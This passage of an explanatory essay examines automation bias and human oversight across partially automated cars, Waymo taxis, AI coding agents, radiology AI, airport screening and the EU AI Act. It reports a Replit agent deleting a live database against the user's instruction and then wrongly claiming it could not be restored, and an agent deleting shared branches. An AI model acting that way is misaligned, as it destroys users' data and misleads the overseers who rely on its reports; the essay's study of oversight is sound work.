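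Cicchino summarizes two studies of Super Cruise, General Motors' partial automation system. One found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with the system on than when driving by hand in similar conditions. The other found no meaningful difference in crash risk on limited-access highways between cars with and without the system. Fewer near misses may not lead to fewer crashes if the remaining emergencies are the ones drivers handle worst.

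These data don't support the strong conclusion or its opposite. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare more and less reliable versions of the same system, but these studies compare cars with a system to cars without one. There is no good evidence that partial automation has raised or lowered the total number of crashes.

Test-track results give some support to the limited conclusion, since drivers who trusted the car more failed to avoid the obstacle more often. Crash rates can't confirm or refute it because they don't show what happened each time the automation failed.

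### Removing the human supervisor

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Waymo's driverless taxis follow the first approach, since their passengers have no duty to watch the road.

Removing the driver takes away a safeguard that, though poor, may be much better than none. On the test track, 72% of the drivers avoided the obstacle when the car did not brake for it. If drivers did equally well on ordinary roads, removing them would multiply such crashes by about 3.6, unless the car became that much better at handling obstacles by itself. Removing the driver also prevents some crashes, such as those in which Tesla drivers switched off the steering without noticing.

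Kusano, Scanlon, Trent Victor and other Waymo employees compared the company's driverless taxis with human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million miles driven through the end of January 2025, the taxis had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the taxis had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

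The comparison controls for road type much better than Tesla's, because the human figures came from the same areas and similar roads. But Waymo supplied the mileage, and its employees did the analysis. The human drivers include people who were drunk, exhausted or in old cars, so a taxi that is safer than their average may not be safer than a sober professional in a new car. 56.7 million miles is also too few to compare death rates, since it is about a fifth of the death-free distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

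A driverless fleet also fails differently from a population of human drivers, because its cars share software and can repeat the same error. In December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of the odd angle between the two trucks. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found the bug after the collisions and had updated its fleet by mid-January. In February 2024, it formally recalled the earlier software, which had been in 444 vehicles.

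The taxis ran the same software and made the same rare mistake within minutes of each other, which two human drivers would have been unlikely to do. If Waymo had had ten times as many cars in Phoenix, more of them might have encountered that tow truck. But Waymo could also correct the mistake in every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a collision improves only their own driving.

When nobody in the car is supposed to intervene, c in the harm formula depends on backup systems, remote staff and engineers who notice a pattern before it hurts someone, rather than on a driver's attention. Remote staff can help with a problem that the software has flagged, but the software may flag nothing when it makes a wrong prediction about a truck's path with high confidence. Like the boiler operator whose alarm never sounds, remote staff would then not know that they need to step in.

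Other people can over-rely on the taxis too. A pedestrian who has seen hundreds of them stop may step in front of the next one without looking. Managers at the company may send the cars onto faster roads because they have done well on slow ones. Regulators may ask for less evidence each time the company expands, particularly if its cars keep having fewer crashes than human drivers. Managers' and regulators' decisions are harder to study than a driver's glances, and a single decision can affect every car in the fleet.

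## How people check the work of AI assistants and agents

An AI agent is easier to supervise than a partially automated car in two respects. A driver may have only a few seconds to notice a stopped car, while a programmer can take all afternoon to read 300 lines of an agent's code and can usually undo a change that turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, though Claude itself classified them.

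In other ways it is harder. A car that drifts out of its lane is obviously going wrong, but faulty code may seem to work for months until someone enters an unusual value. By then other programs may depend on it, so the harm grows with the delay, as it did at Wolfe's bank. There is also far more to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the reasoning an agent writes out, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other agents, which together come too fast for a person to read.

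Checking can also take as long as doing the work. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to write a report, and an agent writes it in five minutes but a thorough check takes 50. The agent saves her five minutes if she does the check and 55 if she skips it, so she has a strong reason to skim the report even if she thinks the agent is mediocre. This makes premise 2 hard to test for AI, because people may check less to save time, whatever they think of the agent's record.

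### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's study includes data on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

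Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption.

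The extra interruptions don't necessarily mean that users watched more closely. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing the next one. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it mainly by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if she watched less closely. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

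People who reached 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions new and experienced users let through, so its published data can't show whether experienced users became complacent. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have stepped in less often because the agent needed less help, which would not be complacency.

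The study is also relevant to the other half of premise 3, that people give more work to systems they trust. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company suggests several causes, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious projects, and product improvements.

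Requiring people to approve every action may not be much of a safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate could be appropriate, since most commands are routine. To find out, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

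That decline fits premise 2 if each harmless request counts as a small success for the agent. But boredom would produce the same decline, and may have done so when people watched a simple automated system for a single failure. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own, so they had less reason to read carefully. And Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

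Users check more carefully when they have a real decision to make. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they found a mistake, but people who routinely approve permission requests evidently don't accept everything.

### Bugs that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people notice an agent's bugs. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. It had a bug in each of the other four, which the built-in tests caught in two tasks and missed in two. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

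Participants fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where the bug remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the built-in tests, but often what they did could not have exposed the bug. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In tasks like this, many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Participants obtained this kind of evidence in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

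The number of tests someone runs is a poor measure of how well they are supervising. Passing tests can even weaken supervision by giving people a reason to stop checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

The experiment also gives some support to a brief first-failure effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came right after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. If the effect is real, a single success was enough to undo the caution participants had learned from a failure. The researchers call the finding suggestive. The second figure comes from only six people, and the bugs varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

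The experiment shows that people overlook hidden bugs even in the work of an agent they have just seen fail. The agent got four of six tasks wrong and was not compared with a better one, so the missed bugs can't be attributed to trust built by a good record. Some participants might have tried harder in their own jobs, since one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed, so practice at delegating work does not seem to have made these programmers better or worse at checking it.

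### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because other things at the company were changing too, the paper's main estimate attributes only part of this rise to AI use, an increase of about 46%.

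Across the company, the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing, and their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310. Within those totals, the number of changes with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were doing more checking than before but still falling behind. Their increased workload could explain the lapse in review even if none of them trusted the AI.

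People also do little checking in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the accepted changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. However, many open-source projects have only one or two active developers, so a change may go unreviewed simply because nobody else is there to review it.

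At the software company, the share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if people were checking less and the AI was writing worse code. The share of proposed changes that the company accepted gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and AI-written changes were as likely to be accepted as others. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because bugs that immediately broke something important would probably have led to reverts.

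Developers revert a buggy change only if someone notices the bug. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious bug, and developers notice and revert half of these. The revert rate is 2%. If the share with serious bugs then doubles to 8% and developers notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an undetected serious bug has risen from 2% to 6%. Weaker review could cause both the increase in bugs and the drop in detection. The acceptance rate is an even worse measure of quality, since a company that reviews less carefully will accept more bad code.

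Developers may also fix a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project than a new feature.

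Two weeks is a short time for a bug that needs unusual circumstances to appear. Much of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the data ended, and the compiler bug at Anthropic had stayed hidden for about eight months. Also, even if AI-written changes are as reliable as the old ones, three times as many changes will contain about three times as many bugs.

### An agent with access to live data

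In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored. Mitchell and colleagues cite a report of the incident as an example of agents silently changing or deleting files.

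Lemkin had already complained that the agent made things up, so he was not a user lulled by a good record. He kept using it because it was useful, and it still had access to his live data. Only his instruction to change nothing protected the database, and nothing forced the agent to obey it. If the agent had been working on a copy, the command it ran would have left the live data intact. Replit responded by separating the databases that developers use for testing from the live ones, which protects users whether or not they trust the agent.

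Most such mistakes are smaller. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent deleted them from the shared copy of the code. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

The difference between beginners and advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* matters more if using AI makes people less skilled. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who hand work to an agent practise less, so they become worse at judging its work and approve more of it without understanding it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same argument in 1983, when she pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need for when it fails.

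Mitchell and colleagues add a step that applies only to systems that learn. Developers often train AI models on people's approval. If tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that write them, and users will then check even less. The researchers present this as a possibility and have not measured it.

They also answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Adapting may therefore be hard, but people can learn quickly with the right feedback. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of hidden bugs in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Some of that improvement may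 have come from practice with the tasks.

Another objection is that better-behaved models will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such models are coming, and that training on users' ratings can't be relied on to produce them, because people like fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to give up oversight now, but it doesn't show that total harm will rise. That depends on whether agents' mistakes become rarer faster than people lose the ability to catch them.

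Most evidence on skill comes from people who used AI to do a task, not from people who supervised it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs afterward, and on average they were not much faster. These developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

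A study of colonoscopy comes closer to showing a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that experienced doctors performed without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4% in the three months after.

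If the tool caused this, it cut doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between them. It also didn't measure where the doctors were looking, so it can't show whether they had lost skill or had got used to waiting for the tool to point things out. The loss would matter most when the tool was unavailable or missed something.

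### Doctors given wrong advice

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Those who received inaccurate advice did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague.

Comparing results under good and bad advice may overstate the harm of bad advice. Suppose doctors are right 60% of the time on their own, 75% with good advice and 45% with bad. Their accuracy is then 40% lower with bad advice than with good, but half of that gap is the benefit of the good advice. The finding about labels matters more for premise 2. If doctors follow a colleague's mistake as readily as a machine's, they may tend to accept advice in general rather than trust AI in particular.

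Users can detect wrong advice by checking it, but it is harder for them to notice what the AI leaves out. Shin gave language models written radiology cases that described both a nodule in the lung and a life-threatening problem, such as air trapped under pressure around the lung. The models mentioned the life-threatening problem almost every time when he asked for all significant findings. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

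These were artificial cases, and some of the models are now old. The problem varied widely between models, and one leading model in Shin's tests showed almost none of it. But a doctor who checked the AI's answer sentence by sentence would have found nothing wrong. The doctor would have to read the whole case to notice the omission, and the AI was supposed to save that reading.

### People who rely on AI too little

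In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. This is good evidence that people can depend on AI without thinking highly of it, but weak evidence that they check its work, since the analyst with the hour-long report may distrust the agent and still skim the report.

Anthropic argues that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, and calls this a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The company admits that these figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs. METR's estimate also assumes a success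 rate of 50%, and it is sensible to watch an agent closely when it has an even chance of failing. Anthropic also sells the agent and would benefit if people used it more.

Experiments that record whether the AI was right give better evidence of under-reliance. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, overrode correct advice from the better of his two imperfect AIs on at least 11% of applications. Doctors may also under-rely on AI. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), published in *JAMA Network Open*, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

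The researchers had written careful instructions for the model when it worked alone, and many of the doctors may not have known how to get equally good answers. Still, some of them probably saw a correct diagnosis from the model and stuck with their own. A warning to trust the AI less would not have helped them, though it might have helped the physicians who accepted bad advice about chest X-rays. Both groups had trouble telling when the advice was right.

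## Ways to keep reliance in line with reliability

Apart from general warnings to trust AI less, most remedies address one of the argument's premises. Developers can look for bugs before many people depend on the software, organisations can make failures easier to notice, and designers can limit the harm from failures that go unnoticed.

### Finding bugs before they spread

In a *staged release*, a company sends new software to a small share of its customers and waits before sending it to the rest. If an update stops computers from starting, as CrowdStrike's did, a company that first sends it to 1% of a million machines will disable 10,000 instead of all of them. The case for staging rests on calculations like this and on past outages that staging could have contained.

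Staging does little to catch failures that are rare or slow to be noticed. A bug that strikes one machine in 50,000 each day has only about an 18% chance of showing up in a one-day trial on 10,000 machines, but would hit about 20 machines a day after a full release to a million. Wolfe's interest error would have passed any trial that ended before someone checked the figures. Staging a security update also leaves customers who are still waiting for it open to the attack it blocks.

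Monitoring after release can catch what a trial misses, but only if the developer hears about failures. Ford learned late of both fatal BlueCruise crashes. The NTSB has asked the regulator to require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes. It also wants these cars to record whether the automation was available, when it would not switch on, what warnings it gave and which parts had faults. Such records would help investigators tell a bug from a known limit. However, they come too late for the first victims, and they suit sudden events like crashes better than gradual errors, such as a program slowly misstating a bank's income.

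Near-misses provide evidence earlier than accidents do because they are more common. If a machine fails once a month and one failure in 50 hurts someone, an organisation that counts only injuries will wait about four years for its first report, while one that counts every failure will have a dozen within a year. The Therac-20's blown fuses were near-misses, and Borger found a deadly bug by investigating why they blew.

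But people can also conclude from near-misses that failures are harmless, as the Therac-25's operators did from its constant stoppages. There may also be too many near-misses to investigate. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them.

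### Keeping people attentive

A car can use a camera to warn drivers who look away, but the camera can't detect what drivers expect the car to do. On Volvo's test track, such warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still expected the car to deal with an obstacle.

The NTSB has asked Ford to make the monitoring systems in new cars add up short glances away from the road and distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone. These changes would probably have produced more warnings in San Antonio, but they would help less when a driver is watching the road and waiting for the car to brake.

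Another approach is to show people which outputs are doubtful. Suppose a program makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers and marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. A reviewer with time for 100 answers can find up to 8 errors by checking the marked ones, whereas a random 100 would contain one error on average.

Marking uncertain answers works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong, and in Philadelphia the confidence of Ford's system was not. Users may also assume that unmarked answers are safe, as some cancer specialists did with unmarked areas of an X-ray. Gaube and colleagues think overseers may need information about uncertainty, but they also cite research in which making systems more transparent did not reliably lead people to understand them or step in.

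Letting people experience failures in training has better experimental support. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants worked with a simulated spacecraft life-support system and an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis by clicking on tank levels and other readings. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not perfectly. The researchers knew which readings a full check required, so they could measure complacency against a standard, as Moray and Inagaki had demanded.

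In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulation with 88 engineering students and warned them all to check every diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its first wrong diagnosis, but only two of the 44 who had seen one failure at the start of the session followed a later wrong diagnosis. This first-failure effect showed no clear sign of fading among the students who worked with the aid for two hours.

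The experiment gives less support to premise 2. Among students who had seen no failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more careless, although the groups were small. Five of the eleven students who made the mistake had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. Most of these five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in, so getting people to open the evidence does not always prevent the mistake.

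The main weakness of failure training is that its lessons are narrow. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained one group with an aid that failed to raise two of its ten alarms, and only told another group that failures could happen. When the aid later missed a fault, 18% of the first group overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the second. Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the participants followed it, almost equally split between the groups, so practice with missed alarms had not taught people to doubt the diagnosis.

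Trainers therefore have to rehearse each kind of failure. They can do this for a system's known limits, but not for undiscovered bugs, because nobody knows what those will do.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in airport baggage, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray picture of a weapon into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was an inserted picture. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the picture removed.

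The share of planted weapons that screeners find estimates the share of real ones they would find, which is c in the harm formula. The same method can estimate how many real errors remain in other work. Suppose an insurer plants 100 wrong figures in AI-written claims summaries, and its staff find 80 of them, along with 40 real mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the staff found about 80% of the real mistakes too. There were then about 50 real mistakes, and the staff missed about 10.

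If staff find only 60% of real mistakes and they found 40, there were about 67 in total, and they missed about 27. Chance also adds uncertainty, since finding 80 of 100 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 71% to 87%.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested the method in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), using four years of records from a European airport that covered 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared these records with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners.

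Scores on planted images are less useful for estimating how many weapons get through. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than they scored on planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. If she finds 79% of real threats, she misses 21%, about twice the 10% implied by her score. The covert tests may also overestimate how many weapons screeners find, since a determined attacker might hide a weapon better than an auditor does.

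One reason for the gap is that some planted images look artificial. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of them to be unrealistic. Screeners may also come to recognise the images, because this airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. The average score rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had got better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images.

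As scores approached 90%, it also became harder to tell good screeners from lucky ones. In the first six months, about 160 images per screener were enough to produce a score dependable enough for decisions such as who needs extra training. In the last six months, it took 324 images, and more than 80% of the screeners had not seen that many.

The study shows that planted errors can measure attention, but not that they maintain it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which detection of planted images began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, so planting evidently didn't prevent the decline. The best reason to expect some benefit from planting errors is the 1993 flight simulation, in which people whose automation varied in reliability caught far more of its failures.

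A company could test how well its staff check an AI's work by planting errors in it, such as swapped names or missing refunds. It would have to remove every planted error that staff missed, or those errors would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The company could plant only the kinds of error that someone had thought of, so a high score would be weak evidence that staff would catch other kinds.

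Conklin and colleagues propose a method for submarine crews who oversee an AI that investigates alerts on the vessel's computer network. The AI would handle most alerts alone when the operator was busy, but would periodically force the operator to review some of them. Nobody has yet tested this *forced-review sampling*. Conklin and colleagues expect it to have the same effect as automation whose reliability varies. That seems doubtful, because reviewing more of the AI's work does not make the AI err more often. If nearly all the sampled decisions are correct, the operator may only get more practice at approving them. Adding planted errors to the sample might solve this.

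### Limiting what a failure can do

Interlocks and similar limits work even when nobody is paying attention, and the best evidence for them is the harm the Therac-25 did without them. A bank could use a separate program to block any payment above $500 that an AI agent tries to make. The bank would also need a daily limit, because a thousand wrong payments of $500 would still cost $500,000.

In cars, limits on when drivers can use automation can keep it out of situations it handles badly. Ford let drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and let them use it hands-free in roadworks with reduced speed limits. The NTSB has asked Ford to make BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on in new cars, and to allow less speeding. It also wants federal guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what each system can do.

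The main weakness of limits is that they make a system less useful, which gives people a reason to loosen them. Each year without an accident makes a $500 cap look more like a nuisance. Keeping the cap then depends on managers remembering that it helped produce the good record.

Independent backups can catch errors that fall within the permitted limits. Wolfe recommends one in No Longer Set's *The Curse of Reliable Software*, which also gives more detail about the $86,000 error. He writes that his client's staff checked the program's figures for the first few months, then stopped because the numbers always matched and checking felt like a waste of effort. This account supports premise 2 better than his others do, though it is still his view of the staff's motives.

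Wolfe thinks users will ignore warnings, so he has programs calculate important numbers in two ways and highlight any difference. In his example, a clerk at a permit office takes a $100 cheque for two $50 permits, but one should have cost $40. The daily report adds up the cheques and the permit fees separately, and shows the $10 difference in bold on a yellow background. The method catches users' mistakes as well as the program's, and nobody has to remember to check.

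Comparing two calculations of the same result won't catch a mistake that both contain. Shared mistakes are more likely if one person writes both calculations, but Knight and Leveson found that they can occur even when different people write them. The comparison also helps only if someone investigates when the results differ.

Making actions reversible also helps, because it gives people more time to notice errors. An agent can edit a copy of a database, and a bank can hold large payments for a day. However, being able to undo an action is of little use if nobody finds the error for six months, and no one can take back a confidential file once a stranger has read it.

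### Why warnings and extra approvers do little

The Berlin experiments are good evidence against relying on warnings, because 80% of the group that had been warned the system might fail still overlooked the first missed alarm. Such a warning doesn't show people when the system is failing or give them time to check.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a broader set of remedies. It divides the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and organisations. For users, it recommends standards for how well people must understand a system before they operate it. When Tesla updated Autopilot after its 2023 recall, for example, drivers got no training, only a written summary they could skip.

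Better understanding would help drivers who overestimate the car, but one of the report's examples suggests that it is not enough. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been absorbed in emails and calls, which he said he knew was not a recommended use, and he presumably understood the product better than most of its drivers.

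Kahn and colleagues compare Airbus, which sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, with Boeing, whose limits warn pilots but let them go further. They consider both approaches safe if the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains any departure to pilots. With MCAS, Boeing departed from its usual approach and did not explain the change to pilots. Designers of AI agents also have to choose whether users can override a safeguard, and users need to know which choice they made.

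Organisations often respond to over-reliance by adding a person who must approve each decision. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors and a second independently catches 80% of the rest, 4% get through. But if the second reviewer assumes the first has caught the errors and so catches only 20% of the rest, 16% get through. An approver who sees only the AI's answer and has a few seconds to check it may catch almost none.

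Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system, which misidentified two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Three people died. In some of its friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the target, and the person confirmed the wrong one. The Army's guidance favoured automatic operation, and critics said its training relied too much on rote drills. The Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged operators to trust it, as premise 2 predicts.

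The US Navy uses a similar system, AEGIS, but trains its crews to make the decisions themselves. Even so, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. As in all accident studies, these cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they show that both approaches can fail but not which fails more often. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly review their policies as the technology changes.

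### Which tasks suit human review

Human review is still worth keeping, since it prevented most of the possible collisions on Volvo's test track. People can also judge whether a decision is fair, and they may have information the system lacks, for example that an applicant's income was low last year because of illness.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer needs access to the signs of a problem and the ability to notice and interpret them. The reviewer also needs the authority and skill to step in, and a way to do so that works in time. Without these, they warn, an organisation may have only the illusion of control, and the reviewer may take the blame for harm they couldn't prevent.

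By these standards, human review suits decisions that are fairly few, can wait, and come with evidence other than the AI's own answer. One example is a loan officer's decision to refuse a large loan, if the officer can phone the applicant first. Another is the decision to approve an agent's plan before the agent starts work. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than single actions.

Human review is a poor safeguard when someone has to watch a dependable system for hours, approve hundreds of routine steps or react within seconds. It is better then to block dangerous actions and have people examine samples and overall results. If an AI is more accurate than its reviewers and they have only their own judgement to check it against, letting them override it freely may add mistakes.

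### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), disregard the output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses.

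The awareness duty looks like the weakest of these, since warnings achieved little in the experiments. The power to stop a system is more useful, but only to someone who has noticed a problem. Article 14 calls for effective oversight without setting a detection rate, so a provider could formally comply with reviewers who miss most errors. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would be one way to check.

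Companies have more time to prepare than the original law allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the NTSB made six new recommendations on 31 March 2026 after the two BlueCruise crashes. It addressed one to the Department of Transportation, three to NHTSA and two to Ford, but it cannot enforce them.

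Ford said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". According to ArcaMax, a Ford spokesperson added that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor. A known limit could still have caused the crashes without any defect or failure, but the spokesperson left out the Board's finding that Ford's poor integration of its speed controls contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Alcohol also doesn't explain why the Ford driver in San Antonio failed to brake, since the Board ruled out intoxication.

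The Board was already dissatisfied with the government's record. It had asked for standard data on automated driving in 2017, and when it issued a new recommendation on data recording, it rated the response "unacceptable" the same day. But it judged NHTSA's response to its earlier requests on driver monitoring acceptable, and noted that the agency was researching how to test monitoring systems.

NHTSA has also issued a standard for automatic emergency braking. The Board says it covers the conditions of both crashes, in which a car traveling at highway speed in the dark approached a stationary vehicle. Cars that meet the standard should be better at stopping for such a vehicle, even if the driver is looking at a phone.
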